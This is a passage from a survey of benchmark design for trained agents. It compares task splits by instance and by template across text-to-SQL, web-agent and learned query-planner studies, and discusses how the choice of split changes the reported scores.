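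With this split, a small T5 model translated about 95% of the answerable test questions correctly on each of two hospital databases. Many of the questions need long queries with several layers, but the model had been trained on all the templates. Its remaining errors came mostly from matching words in the question to the wrong tables, columns or values. Some test questions combine a familiar template with a time expression that it never had in training, such as "on the last hospital visit". Lee and colleagues give examples of these that the model translated correctly, but they don't report a separate success rate for them.

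Like other instance splits, this design makes sense if the templates cover nearly everything users will ask. Finegan-Dollak and colleagues accept a question split under the same condition, and recommend reporting both kinds of split when it isn't met. A poll of future users is decent evidence of coverage, though Lee and colleagues acknowledge that one hospital may not represent others.

*More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) uses a similar design for language-model agents that learn by storing past experience in memory. For each of ScienceWorld's 30 kinds of task, it draws five instances at random for training and two for testing, so the agents have experience of every kind of task before the test.

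CSS offers three splits, and comparing the first two shows how much this choice affects scores. The first divides its 4,340 original examples at random, with 80% for training and 10% each for validation and test. Each template has ten examples, so the chance that a given template is missing from training is about one in ten million, and in practice this split resembles EHRSQL's design. The second divides the 434 templates in the same proportions. RATSQL, a text-to-SQL system that uses the structure of the database, produced the right query, ignoring slot values, for 89.0% of test questions under the first split and 58.9% under the second. Another system, LGESQL, fell from 90.8% to 58.5%. Both splits use the same examples and the same amount of training data, so the drop of about 30 points comes almost entirely from holding out whole templates.

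The third split holds out entire databases, and RATSQL's score falls to 43.4%. This figure is harder to compare with the other two because Zhang and colleagues needed more databases to make the split. They created 19 by merging, splitting and relinking the tables of the original two, which raised the total to 33,620 examples. RATSQL therefore had far more training data but still did worse on the held-out databases, which store much the same medical information in differently arranged tables.

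## What web agents gain on templates they did not train on

WebArena, the set of working website copies, came with 812 test tasks and no training tasks. Anyone who wants to train an agent on its sites has to split the 812, and whether they split by task or by template matters a lot. Zhou and colleagues made about three tasks from each of their 241 templates, so with a split by task, a test task will usually have similar tasks from the same template in the training set. For example, one template produces one question about the best-selling product in 2022 and another about the three best-selling products in 2023.

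Zhou and colleagues point out that tasks from one template can require different steps, because what they share is mainly the meaning of the request. On the shop's admin site, changing the date leaves nearly every click the same. But another template asks for an account on one site that matches the user's account on a second site, and both sites are slots, so changing a slot can send the agent to a different website. A shared template in WebArena therefore makes it possible to reuse a training solution, but doesn't guarantee that it will work.

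### How many test tasks share a template with training

WebArena-Lite is a common split of WebArena's 812 tasks. Another team selected 165 of them as a smaller test set that takes fewer resources to run, which leaves 647 for training. In *Learning to Contextualize Web Pages for Enhanced Decision Making by LLM Agents*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that 117 of the 165 test tasks share a template with a training task, while the other 48 do not.

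The paper counts 190 templates, not 241, and doesn't explain the difference. The number matters because it depends on which templates are treated as the same. If the paper merged templates with nearly the same wording, its 48 "unseen" tasks met a stricter standard for being unseen than the original list of 241 would have set.

Training and test templates overlap more in *MAG* (Gan, Wei and colleagues, 2026). *MAG* takes the 581 WebArena tasks for which an earlier agent had produced successful demonstrations and splits them into 407 training tasks and 174 test tasks. Of the test tasks, 159 share a template with a training task.

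*AgentHER* (Ding, 2026) describes a "strict task-disjoint" split, with 612 tasks for training and 200 for testing. No task appears in both sets, but the described procedure only balances task categories and does not keep tasks from the same template together. If a test task shares its template with three other tasks, the chance that a random split of this size puts all three in the test set is about 1.5%. So most of the 200 test tasks probably share a template with at least one training task.

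This affects how to read Ding's results. AgentHER turns an agent's failures into training data by finding a goal that the failed attempt did achieve. In one case, an agent had to list a user's open GitLab issues that nobody had updated for 30 days. It found 11 open issues but none that had gone that long without an update. AgentHER kept the agent's steps and changed the request to listing the open issues with their labels and dates. Ding then fine-tuned models on such pairs of requests and steps, with no further trial and error.

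After this training, Qwen2.5-7B solved 27.8% of all 812 tasks and 26.5% of the 200 held-out ones, up from 8.6% and 8.2%. Ding concludes that the improvement isn't an artefact of testing on training tasks, and the scores support that. Because the 812 tasks include the 200, the gap between training and held-out tasks is slightly larger than these scores suggest. If the same trained model produced both scores, it solved about 28.2% of the 612 training tasks, 1.7 points above its held-out score. The untrained model had a gap of about 0.5 points in the same direction. The gap after training is small, but it mostly compares training tasks with new instances of the same templates.

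Even a template split would not be quite enough for a method like this, because a failed attempt on a training template can receive a new goal that matches a test template. A designer would also have to check the rewritten goals. Ding's test on ToolBench, a benchmark of calls to online tools, is better evidence that the training carries over to other kinds of task. Qwen2.5-7B trained only on WebArena data scored 66.6% on ToolBench, up from 44.6% before training, and it could not have done this by recalling WebArena templates.

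### Gains on seen and unseen templates

Gan and colleagues report separate scores for seen and unseen templates. Their agent works from screenshots. At each step it chooses an action and writes a short instruction that would help a person do the same thing. The agent is Qwen3.5 9B, a fairly small model, which they trained in two stages.

In the first stage, the agent imitated the demonstrations, which raised its share of steps with valid commands from 19% to about 97%. But it solved 12 of the 174 test tasks, two fewer than the untrained model, partly because it learned to declare tasks finished too early.

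The second stage was reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for a finished task and 0 otherwise. The agent made six attempts at each task, and the training favoured attempts that scored above the group's average. When all six failed, their scores were equal, so the agent learned nothing from them. This happened so often that ten earlier training runs had produced no lasting improvement. Gan and colleagues therefore had GPT-5.5, a much stronger commercial model, try each of the 407 training tasks twice. It solved 139 at least once, and they added its successful attempts to the agent's own. After ten rounds, the agent solved 23 test tasks.

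| Model | Seen templates (159 tasks) | Unseen templates (15 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| 9B agent after imitation | 11 solved (6.9%) | 1 solved |
| 9B agent after reinforcement learning | 22 solved (13.8%) | 1 solved |
| GPT-5.5, with no training on these tasks | 58 solved (36.5%) | 7 solved |

Reinforcement learning doubled the number of successes on seen templates and added none on unseen ones. The 15 unseen tasks don't seem unusually hard, since GPT-5.5 solved almost half of them. Gan and colleagues report that the other commercial models' success rates didn't drop on them either. They caution that 15 tasks are too few for firm conclusions, but they advise interpreting their training results as showing generalisation mostly within templates.

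The caution is justified because even if the trained agent's true success rate were 13.8% on both old and new templates, it would solve at most one of 15 tasks about 37% of the time. Task length could also matter, since all of the agent's improvement came on tasks that took eight steps or fewer in the demonstrations, and Gan and colleagues do not report the lengths of the 15 tasks separately.

Lee and colleagues got a different result on WebArena-Lite. Their system, LCoW, raised the success rate of a GPT-4o agent by about 6 percentage points on both the 117 tasks with seen templates and the 48 with unseen ones. They trained a separate module, based on the small model Llama-3.1-8B, to rewrite each web page before GPT-4o reads it, and did not train GPT-4o itself. The rewritten page keeps the parts that matter for the task and explains what they do.

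To train the module, Lee and colleagues took pages from successful attempts and generated several rewritten versions of each. They asked several language models to predict the next action from each version, and used the version that led the most models to the correct action as a training example. They had successful attempts for 363 of the 647 training tasks, so some of the 117 test tasks may count as seen even though the module never learned from a success on their template.

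### Why the two results differ

The results hardly contradict each other, though they seem to. A gain of 6 points on 15 tasks would be less than one extra success, so Gan and colleagues could easily have missed an improvement of the size that Lee and colleagues report. The evidence from LCoW is also weak, since 6 points on 48 tasks is about three tasks.

If the difference is real, the most likely reason is that the two groups trained different things. Gan and colleagues trained the model that chooses the actions, and rewarded it for whole attempts that succeeded on the training tasks. It could improve by learning a route through a site for each kind of request, which would be of little use for a new kind. The LCoW module learns to pick out and explain tables, menus and search boxes, and never chooses an action. Those elements appear on many pages whatever the request is.

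In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, a test task from an unseen template, the agent must find the status of the user's latest order. GPT-4o failed when it had the full page because it couldn't find the latest order. It succeeded after the module copied out the right row of the order table. The module had trained on many pages with tables, though never on this kind of request.

The size of the model that makes the decisions is another possible reason. GPT-4o could already handle many new requests and needed help with reading the page, while the 9B agent was weak at both. These two experiments can't separate this explanation from the first because they differ in both respects. Lee and colleagues did combine the module with a small agent, Llama-3.1-8B, on WorkArena, the benchmark on the business platform ServiceNow. The share of tasks it solved rose from 1.2% to 37.0%. However, the module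 had trained on other instances of all 33 WorkArena tasks, so this result doesn't show whether a small agent would gain on new tasks.

### New tasks made from familiar operations

Lee and colleagues also used WorkArena to test how new a task can be before the gains disappear. They trained the module on only 13 of the 33 tasks, then tested it on 14 other tasks from the same broad categories, such as filling in a different form, and on all six tasks that involve filtering a list. No training task involved filtering.

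On the 14 tasks from familiar categories, the module raised GPT-4o's success rate from 35.7% to 42.9% and that of a weaker model, Gemini-1.5-flash, from 14.5% to 37.1%. On the filtering tasks, both models scored 0% with or without the module. Lee and colleagues found that the module left out the control that opens the hidden filter menu. No training task had required that control, so the module classed it as irrelevant, and an agent can't click on something that isn't in its description of the page. Since both models also failed when given the full page, the gap in the module's training is probably not the only obstacle.

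Lee and colleagues also trained the module on five of WebArena's sites and tested it on the sixth, a shop, where GPT-4o's success rate rose from 17.4% to 21.7%. The module therefore had less trouble with a new website that had familiar search boxes and date pickers than with a new operation. This is a reason to describe a split by the operations and controls it holds out, because the "new site" test was easier here than the "new task category" test, although the names suggest the opposite.

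The WorkArena split by Vattikonda and colleagues creates relatively little distribution shift, because six of its seven test tasks have close relatives among the 24 training tasks. The researchers first trained Llama-3.1-8B to imitate successful attempts by a larger teacher model, then continued with reinforcement learning. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Model | New instances of the 24 training tasks | The 7 held-out tasks |
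|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 8.3 | 4.2 |
| After imitation | 28.4 | 26.4 |
| After imitation and reinforcement learning | 35.4 | 28.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, its teacher | 36.0 | 44.0 |
| GPT-4o | 42.1 | 55.7 |

The trained agent nearly matched its teacher on the training tasks but scored 15 points lower than the teacher on the held-out tasks. The agent's own scores on the two sets differ by only 6.6 points, but this small gap may overstate how well it generalises. The teacher and GPT-4o both did better on the held-out tasks than on the training tasks, which suggests that the held-out tasks are easier.

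Gains from imitation also seem to have carried over better than gains from reinforcement learning. Imitation added about 20 points on the training tasks and 22 on the held-out tasks. Reinforcement learning then added 7.0 points on the training tasks and 2.4 on the held-out tasks. This resembles Gan and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning helped only on seen templates, but each score has a standard error of about two points, so the difference between 7.0 and 2.4 could be chance. A second model, Qwen-2.5-7B, showed a weaker version of the same pattern, gaining 7.5 and 4.0 points from reinforcement learning. Its teacher, Qwen-2.5-72B, did worse on the held-out tasks than on the training tasks, so which set is easier depends on the model.

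The first column of scores, for practised tasks, would be inflated if the agent had trained on the same instances it was tested on. The scores on the seven held-out tasks would not be affected. In WorkArena, a seed determines the details of an instance, such as which values to enter in a form. Vattikonda and colleagues tested seeds 0 to 2 of each training task and seeds 0 to 9 of each held-out task, and the overlap between these ranges is harmless because they apply to different tasks. They describe the tested instances as held out but don't list the seeds they used for training, so a reader can't confirm that the agent never practised on seeds 0 to 2 of the training tasks.

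They used the same two kinds of test on MiniWoB++, a collection of small tasks that each fit on a single page. The trained Llama agent improved from 29.5% to 67.2% on new instances of training tasks and from 36.4% to 63.3% on held-out tasks. However, many of the 23 held-out tasks are variants of training tasks. For instance, the test includes the easy version of a tab-clicking task whose medium and hard versions are in training, so a held-out task can be easier than the versions the agent has practised.

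### A template split and a random reward

In *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, Che, Yan and colleagues (2026) split tasks by template from the start. They used VisualWebArena, a benchmark like WebArena in which the agent has to work with images, and held out whole templates within each of its three websites. The agent had therefore trained on the sites, but not on the kinds of request in the test. They trained on data from 437 tasks and tested on 201.

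The 201 test tasks only involve finding or displaying things. Che and colleagues removed tasks that involve placing orders or publishing posts, because these actions change the shared website and can interfere with other attempts. So the results don't cover new kinds of request that change something on a site.

Che and colleagues asked whether agents get better at acting when they learn to predict what an action will do. In the usual version of this training, the agent predicts the next page and receives a reward if the prediction is close to the real one. In their experiment on VisualWebArena, the agent, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, still wrote out its reasoning and a prediction, but a coin flip decided whether its reward was 1 or 0.

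The agent still improved after training with random rewards. With 64 attempts at each of the 201 test tasks, it solved 80 tasks (39.80%) at least once, compared with 70 (34.83%) for the untrained model. The 95% interval for this gain is 1 to 19 tasks, so the effect is probably real but could be very small. The average success rate of a single attempt rose only from 11.48% to 12.66%.

Che and colleagues found that the trained agent got stuck less often. The share of its steps that repeated earlier actions fell from 56.9% to 46.1%, and it more often chose to end an attempt instead of hitting a limit. Repeating itself less will help an agent on almost any template, including ones it did not train on. The gains on new templates can't come from recalling a template, because the split kept every test template out of training, or from rewards for good predictions or finished tasks, because there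 were none.

A template split therefore rules out one explanation for a good score but leaves others. To credit a gain on new templates to what an agent learned about the sites, a researcher also needs to know how much the agent would have gained from training with uninformative rewards. Che and colleagues made this comparison in a version of the household simulator ALFWorld that lists the available actions at each step. The untrained model succeeded in 11.5% of single attempts. Training with random rewards raised this to 30.4%, and training instead with rewards for correct predictions raised it to 37.3%, so nearly three-quarters of the improvement didn't depend on the content of the reward.

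## Database query planning: three ways to split the same queries

Researchers have trained the same database query planning agents on the same 113 queries under three different splits, two by instance and one by template. The results can show how much the choice of split changed the scores. Most of the web experiments can't show this because they divided their tasks in only one way.

### How an agent plans a query

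A database keeps its information in tables. A film database might have one table of films, one of companies and one that records which company made which film. To list the films that French companies made after 2000, the database has to join the three tables, which means matching the rows that belong together. It could start from the French companies and look up their films, or start from the recent films and look up their companies. Both routes give the same list, but one may produce far more intermediate rows and take much longer.

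The database also needs a method for each join. A nested loop join goes through one table row by row and searches the other for matches. A hash join first builds a lookup table from one table, and a merge join sorts both tables and reads them side by side. All these choices form the query's plan, and the program that makes them is the planner, or query optimizer.

The number of possible plans grows very quickly with the number of tables. *GenJoin* (Sulimov, Lehmann and Stockinger, 2024) gives the number of join orders for T tables as T! × C(T − 1). T! is the number of sequences of the tables, and the Catalan number C(T − 1) is the number of ways to group one sequence into pairwise joins. Four tables give 24 × 5 = 120 join orders, and 17 tables give about 10²².

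A traditional planner estimates how many rows each step would produce and looks for the plan with the lowest estimated cost. The row estimates are often poor. Leis, Gubichev and colleagues (2025) recall in *Still Asking* that every database system they had tested ten years earlier was routinely wrong by a factor of ten or more on larger joins. In PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, roughly 10% of the test queries didn't finish in a reasonable time because of these errors.

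A reinforcement-learning agent can instead learn from how long its plans take. In the version by Liu, Kamali and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Framework Using Deep Reinforcement Learning for Join Order Selection*, an episode starts with all the query's tables separate. Each action joins two tables or intermediate results, and the episode ends when everything is joined. The reward is 0 until then, and the final reward is

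r = log(cost of the baseline plan / cost of the agent's plan)

The reward compares the cost of the agent's plan with that of a baseline plan from PostgreSQL's own search. The cost is the database's estimate early in training and the measured running time later. The reward depends on the ratio of the two costs, so quick and slow queries are on the same scale. If the baseline costs 100 and the agent's plan costs 90, the reward is about +0.046, and if the costs are swapped, it is about −0.046. The context is the query together with the contents of the database.

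### The Join Order Benchmark and STACK

The usual test for these agents is the Join Order Benchmark (JOB), from *How Good Are Query Optimizers, Really?* (2015). It has 113 queries about a 21-table copy of the Internet Movie Database. One of the paper's authors wrote the queries by hand from 33 templates. Leis and colleagues claim only that a database system has no good reason to do badly on these queries, not that they represent real workloads.

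Each template has two to six variants, labelled 1a, 1b, 1c and so on. The variants join the same tables in the same way and differ only in their filters. One might select films made before 2000 and another films made in 2023, or one might filter by genre and another by name. A slot in a JOB template therefore holds a whole set of filters, and changing them can change the task much more than a new date does on the shop site.

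STACK is a larger benchmark built on data from the StackExchange question-and-answer websites. It has 6,191 queries but only 16 templates, each with 100 to 1,010 variants.

Two variants of a template can need different plans because a filter affects how many rows enter a join. *Is Your Learned Query Optimizer Behaving As You Expect?* (Lehmann, Sulimov and Stockinger, 2024) gives an example, although the experiment was testing something else. Disabling two of PostgreSQL's ways of reading tables made query 28a run 5.5 times faster, but 28b, from the same template, took 1.9 times as long. An agent that reused its plan for one variant on another would sometimes do badly. More often, according to Sulimov and colleagues, good plans for variants of the same template share some parts, so practice on one can help with the others.

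### Three splits of the same queries

To measure how much this practice helps, Lehmann and colleagues made three kinds of split, which they expected to be easy, medium and hard:

- The leave-one-out split puts exactly one variant of each template in the test and the rest in training.
- The random split ignores templates and puts 20% of the queries in the test.
- The template split, which they call base query sampling, keeps all variants of a template on the same side, with about 20% in the test.

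This is how one example of each split treats the first 11 queries of JOB:

| Split | Test queries from 1a–1d | Test queries from 2a–2d | Test queries from 3a–3c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1b | 2d | 3b |
| Random | 1c | 2b, 2d | none |
| Template | none | all four | all three |

The leave-one-out ("easy") and random ("medium") splits are both instance splits, and they differ less than their labels suggest. If a random split puts a query in the test set and its template has three variants, there is only about a 4% chance that the other two are also in the test set, leaving the agent with no training on that template. With four variants, the chance is below 1%. Only the template split reliably tests an agent on templates it has not trained on.

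### How the planners did

Lehmann and colleagues trained five planners on three splits of each kind. Neo and Balsa build a complete plan step by step, using a neural network that predicts running times. Bao leaves the planning to PostgreSQL but can disable certain join methods and ways of reading tables. HybridQO gives PostgreSQL hints for starting its plan, then chooses among the resulting candidates. LEON learns to rank a very large number of candidate plans.

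PostgreSQL's own planner was the reference agent. It had not trained on any of the queries, so its results show how hard each test set is. All six planners used the same database settings except for genetic search, which PostgreSQL uses instead of a full search when a query joins many tables. Genetic search was on only for Bao and PostgreSQL's own planner. The researchers ran each query three times and counted only the third run, because the first is usually slower while the database loads data into memory.

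The table summarises the results on JOB. Times are total seconds for a whole test set, and the comparisons for Bao and LEON exclude the time spent choosing plans.

| Planner | Leave-one-out split | Random split | Template split |
|---|---|---|---|
| PostgreSQL | about 30 s | 28 s | used as the reference |
| HybridQO | level with PostgreSQL, ahead on one split of three | level, ahead on one of three | level on all three |
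| Bao | level | 25 s, not a significant lead | level on one of three |
| LEON | 58 s | two queries timed out | largely level |
| Neo | 93 s | level on two of three | three test queries timed out on one split |
| Balsa | 134 s | level on two of three | 15 queries, some from training, timed out on one split |

Only Bao and HybridQO roughly followed the expected order of difficulty. Bao was about as fast as PostgreSQL until whole templates were missing from its training, at which point HybridQO also lost the small lead over PostgreSQL that it had on some of the other splits. Neo's and Balsa's total times were a third to half as long on the random splits as on the supposedly easiest ones. LEON came closest to PostgreSQL on the supposedly hardest splits.

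The order did not hold on STACK either, where Lehmann and colleagues used 14 templates with eight variants each. HybridQO beat PostgreSQL on the leave-one-out split and matched it on the template split, but some of its queries timed out on the random split.

Most of the learned planners look worse when you count planning time. On the leave-one-out split of JOB, Bao spent 8.5 seconds longer on planning than PostgreSQL, which made Bao 25% slower overall. LEON took about 9.6 hours to plan queries that ran in under a minute.

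### Why total seconds can mislead

The splits test Neo and Balsa on different queries, so their times don't show that the planners generalise better with less related training. A leave-one-out test on JOB has 33 queries, one per template, while a random test has about 23. Some queries finish in a few hundredths of a second and others take more than ten seconds, so moving one slow query into or out of the test set can change the total time more than moving a dozen quick ones.

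PostgreSQL, the reference agent, took about 30 seconds on the leave-one-out tests and 28 on the random ones, so the two were almost equally demanding for it. The number of queries therefore can't explain why Neo and Balsa became two to three times faster.

Lehmann and colleagues don't explain this result, but a few very bad plans could be responsible. Neo's total on the leave-one-out tests was about 60 seconds longer than PostgreSQL's, and a handful of queries could account for all of that. A leave-one-out test always has a variant from every template, including those that a given planner handles worst, while a random test may miss them. We can't tell from PostgreSQL's total whether a test contains queries that are hard for Neo, because the same queries may be easy for PostgreSQL.

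Bad plans also affect the total runtime more than good ones. A planner can save at most the time PostgreSQL takes, but a bad plan can run until it reaches the time limit. The possible savings on JOB may be much smaller still, because according to *JOB-Complex* (2025), both PostgreSQL and learned planners are already almost optimal on it.

One remedy is to divide the agent's time by the reference agent's time. Workload relative latency is the agent's total time divided by the reference's total time. Liu and colleagues instead take the geometric mean of the per-query ratios. Suppose the reference, PostgreSQL, needs 10 seconds for one query and 0.1 seconds for another, and the agent needs 8 seconds and 0.4 seconds. The workload relative latency is 8.4 / 10.1 = 0.83, so the agent looks 17% faster. The geometric mean is √(0.8 × 4) = 1.79, so the agent looks 79% slower. The results differ because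 the total mostly reflects the slow query, while the geometric mean gives both queries equal weight. Neither measure makes results on two different sets of queries fully comparable.

### Testing every query under every split

Sulimov and colleagues solved this problem by testing the same queries under each kind of split. For each kind, they divided the queries into three folds, tested on each in turn and added up the three test times. A difference between two kinds of split therefore can't come from different test queries.

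With three folds, the leave-one-out split holds out about a third of each template's variants at a time, which is one query for many templates. The template split holds out about a third of the templates.

They compared HybridQO with AutoSteer, a planner that extends Bao's approach to more settings, and with their own planner, GenJoin. GenJoin doesn't use reinforcement learning, but learns from pairs of faster and slower plans to suggest a join method for each pair of tables. PostgreSQL took 154 seconds for all of JOB, and the table shows how much faster or slower the learned planners were, excluding the planners' own computing time.

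| Planner | Leave-one-out split | Random split | Template split |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenJoin | 50 s faster | 53 s faster | 49 s faster |
| AutoSteer | 9 s slower | 7 s slower | 73 s slower |
| HybridQO | 55 s slower | 58 s slower | 25 s slower |

The leave-one-out and random splits now give almost the same results, as expected when nearly every test query has a closely related training query. The large, puzzling difference between these two splits in the earlier experiment does not appear here, but this comparison did not include Neo and Balsa, which had shown it.

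Holding out whole templates made almost no difference to GenJoin, but AutoSteer got much worse and HybridQO improved. AutoSteer's three trained models varied so much that its 73-second deficit is not statistically significant. Sulimov and colleagues suggest that its losses come mainly from changing PostgreSQL's default plan when that plan is already the best, as it is for 5% to 13% of queries, depending on the split. They don't explain HybridQO's improvement. If the improvement is real, training on variants of the test queries made HybridQO's plans for them worse, perhaps because it learned to make choices that suited one set of filters but not another.

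On STACK, AutoSteer was again the planner that depended most on familiar templates. It was 15 seconds faster than PostgreSQL on the leave-one-out split and 2 seconds slower on the template split. HybridQO was 10 seconds slower than PostgreSQL on the leave-one-out split, though that result was very unstable, and 3 seconds faster on the template split.

The choice of test queries also changed which planner won on STACK. Once Sulimov and colleagues included planning time, GenJoin lost to PostgreSQL on all three kinds of split, because it took about 24 seconds to plan queries that PostgreSQL ran in about 81 seconds. On a separate test of only the 19 slowest STACK queries, GenJoin won by a significant margin, because those queries run long enough for its plans to save more time than the extra planning takes.

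### The same queries on a changed database

Databases grow, so a planner can face a distribution shift even if the queries stay the same. The same plan then takes a different amount of time, which changes the reward, and the agent gets different row estimates from the database, which changes its observations.

Lehmann and colleagues used Bao to test what happens when a database grows after training. They made a smaller copy of the film database by deleting a random half of the films, along with the rows in other tables that depended on them. They chose the film table because every JOB query uses it. Random deletion kept the mix of values about the same, so the two databases differed mainly in size. They trained some Bao models on the half-size database and others on the full one, using the same template split, and compared their plans.

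Several queries became much slower with the Bao models trained on half the data, although Bao seemed well suited to this change. Its network receives row counts and estimated costs but not table names, and PostgreSQL updates its statistics when the data changes. Query 31c took 8.4 seconds instead of 0.35, and 17a took 12.2 seconds instead of 2.7. For query 16b, one of the four models hit the time limit and the other three chose plans that were 19 seconds slower. Some queries improved, but the gains were smaller, with the largest a factor of 1.9 for query 7c.

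Lehmann and colleagues conclude that updating the statistics is not enough and that the planner must be retrained. They report results for individual queries without a total, so the experiment shows that growth can cause serious failures but not how much it slowed the whole workload. DARELab's *LQO Evaluation*, a broader comparison of seven learned planners, also found that most did much worse with changed data or with joins absent from their training. One of the seven, LOGER, ran JOB up to 2.11 times as fast as PostgreSQL.

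No split of the queries could have revealed these failures, because training and test use the same copy of the database. A designer who expects the data to change needs a separate test of how the agent handles changed data, which could be combined with any of the three splits.

### What later studies adopted

Many studies still let the same templates appear in both the training and test sets. *LQRS* (2025), which studies a planner that can revise a plan while the query is running, generates 1,000 training queries from a benchmark's own templates, then tests on the original 113 JOB queries. *Delta* (2025) splits JOB randomly into 94 training and 19 test queries, although it holds out whole templates on another benchmark, TPC-DS.

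*Probe-Based Routing for Join Optimizer Selection* (2026), which presents a method for choosing between existing planners for each query, averages its results over 50 random splits. With so few queries, this helps by reducing the influence of a lucky or unlucky split. But most test queries in each split still have a variant in the training set, so averaging makes the estimate more precise without making the test harder.

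Liu and colleagues instead divided JOB's 33 templates into 11 folds of three and tested on each fold in turn. This shows where each planner is weak, which a single split can't do. An earlier planner called RTOS did badly on templates 19 and 27, while another, JOGGER, did badly on 8, 11, 15 and 33. A single split could therefore have favoured either planner, depending on which templates it held out.

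The rotation measured the database's estimated costs, not actual running times. Liu and colleagues report that running times on JOB with their planner, GTDD, averaged 0.60 of those with PostgreSQL's search (geometric mean). They describe holding out only one template for this part, but their per-template results cover many more, so the average probably reflects mostly templates that GTDD had trained on.

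In *RELOAD*, Lee, Sim and colleagues (2026) used one of Lehmann and colleagues' template splits unchanged, with 87 JOB queries for training and 26 for testing. They chose it to prevent "structure leakage", where an agent scores well because it recognises the structure of a training query. RELOAD adds to existing planners. It trains the agent more on recent experiences and on those whose running times the agent predicted badly, and it starts training from parameters that already suit several groups of queries. The table shows the workload relative latency of Balsa with RELOAD, where values below 1 are faster than PostgreSQL.

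| Benchmark | Training queries | Test queries | Relative time, training | Relative time, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JOB | 87 | 26 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| TPC-DS | 42 | 15 | 0.73 | 1.02 |
| Star Schema Benchmark | 10 | 3 | 0.88 | 0.85 |

On JOB, the agent beat PostgreSQL by as much on new templates as on those it had trained on. On TPC-DS, it lost its whole advantage on new templates, but the two test sets were also chosen differently. For TPC-DS, Lee and colleagues held out the five most complex of 19 templates, so the test queries were harder as well as new. They also held out the most complex group of queries in the Star Schema Benchmark, but that test has only three queries.

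Lee and colleagues also counted failures on individual queries. An agent failed on a query if its plan was always slower than PostgreSQL's, or if it was faster at some point in training and later became slower. They ignored differences within the normal variation of PostgreSQL's running times. Balsa alone failed on 16 of the 26 JOB test queries. With RELOAD, it still failed on nine, even though it cut the total time by 36%.

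Some details make the JOB result less certain. All 113 queries are used for either training or testing, which leaves none for validation, and Lee and colleagues compared versions of RELOAD on the test queries. If they chose the final version that way, 0.64 is somewhat too favourable. They also name templates 17 and 28 when discussing where planners were weak on JOB, but neither is in their list of test templates, so it isn't clear whether all the weaknesses they describe are on new templates.

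Lee and colleagues argue that their split shows that RELOAD's gains come from "genuine structural robustness" rather than memorised patterns. The split prevents RELOAD from reusing a plan from another variant of the same template, but it could still have reused parts of plans, because different JOB templates often join some of the same tables. Lee and colleagues also didn't test RELOAD on a random split, so we can't tell how much structure leakage would have helped it. The results for HybridQO suggest that familiar templates don't always help.

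## Testing on a separately written set of tasks

A template split stops an agent from practising on close variants of the test tasks, but the test tasks still come from the same source as the training tasks. The same team wrote all the queries in the Join Order Benchmark (JOB), for example, so a held-out JOB template probably has a lot in common with the others. To avoid this, a designer can train the agent on one collection of tasks and test it on a separately written one.

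On the shop's admin site, someone who had never seen the four templates might ask the agent to find the customer who has spent the most since March, or to correct the address on an order. The first request needs a calculation and the second changes a record, so neither can be done by sorting or filtering alone. Such requests are probably closer to what the shop's staff would ask. But if the agent fails, the designer can't easily tell whether the wording, the pages, the operations or just the difficulty caused the failure. Holding out "filter customers" creates a smaller shift, but the designer knows exactly what changed between training and testing.

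The two collections can use the same database or website, test the same skill on different material, or belong to different environments altogether.

### Balsa on four sets of test queries

*Balsa* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2022) tested a query planner of the same name on three splits of JOB and on a separate query set, Ext-JOB. The planner learns first from rough cost estimates and then from real running times. The table shows PostgreSQL's total running time divided by Balsa's, so 1.7 means PostgreSQL took 1.7 times as long.

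| Test | Training queries | Test queries | Speed-up, training | Speed-up, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random split of JOB | 94 | 19 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| The 19 slowest JOB queries | 94 | 19 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| The four slowest JOB templates | 93 | 20 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Ext-JOB | 113 (all of JOB) | 24 | – | none |

Balsa did nearly as well on the four held-out templates as on the random split, but those templates were the slowest, so a better plan could save more time on them. On the 19 slowest queries the speed-up was only 1.3, although some of those queries probably had variants in the training set. These figures therefore don't measure how much harder new templates are for Balsa. On Ext-JOB, though, Balsa came close to PostgreSQL but didn't beat it.

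Ext-JOB comes from *Neo* (2019), the paper that introduced the planner Neo. Its 24 queries use the same film database as JOB but share no filters or join graphs with it. A join graph shows which tables a query joins to each other.

The Ext-JOB queries also have fewer joins, with an average of five compared with eight in JOB. Row estimates tend to be more accurate when there are fewer joins, so PostgreSQL's plans may be harder to improve on. That could explain a smaller speed-up, but some improvement was still possible, because a later version of Balsa did beat PostgreSQL on these queries.

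### Learning from eight agents

Yang and colleagues thought a single agent's experience might be too narrow, because an agent settles on certain kinds of plan as it trains. If hash joins and nested loop joins work equally well on the training queries, one agent may use mostly hash joins and another mostly nested loops. Either habit works on those queries but can hurt performance on an unfamiliar query that needs the other kind of join.

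They therefore took eight agents that had trained separately on JOB and trained a new network on their merged records of plans and running times, without running any more queries. One agent had tried about 27,000 different plans, and the eight together had tried 197,000. The new agent matched PostgreSQL on Ext-JOB immediately. After 50 more rounds of training on JOB, it was 20% faster than PostgreSQL on Ext-JOB, although it had never trained on an Ext-JOB query.

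For comparison, they retrained a network on just one agent's records and gave it the same 50 rounds of practice. That network never matched PostgreSQL, so neither the retraining nor the extra practice can explain the improvement. The merged records were more varied but also contained seven times as many plans, so it is less clear whether variety or quantity made the difference. The researchers could have separated the two by training one agent until it had tried 197,000 plans.

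All eight agents practised on the same 113 queries. Balsa's failure on Ext-JOB therefore depended on how many different plans the agent had tried for those queries, as well as on having too few kinds of training query.

*LQRS* describes a similar problem with its planner, which can revise plans while a query is running. The paper trains the planner on either JOB or Ext-JOB and tests it on both. The planner still beat Spark SQL, the system it extends, but its performance dropped by up to 35% across these tests and two others with changed data. In many cases, it missed the best plan because it had rarely tried the necessary action in training.

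Some published results on Ext-JOB don't test this kind of shift. In the main experiment in *LQRS*, the planner trained on queries from Ext-JOB's own templates, then ran the 24 original Ext-JOB queries in 20% less time than Spark SQL. Ext-JOB was written separately from JOB, but this experiment used it for an instance split.

### What else is different about Ext-JOB

Lehmann and colleagues object that Ext-JOB also contains operators that never occur in JOB, such as GROUP BY, which collects rows into groups, and ORDER BY, which sorts the result. Because a merge join sorts its tables, its output may already be in the right order. This gives an advantage to any planner that prefers merge joins, regardless of how well it handles new join graphs.

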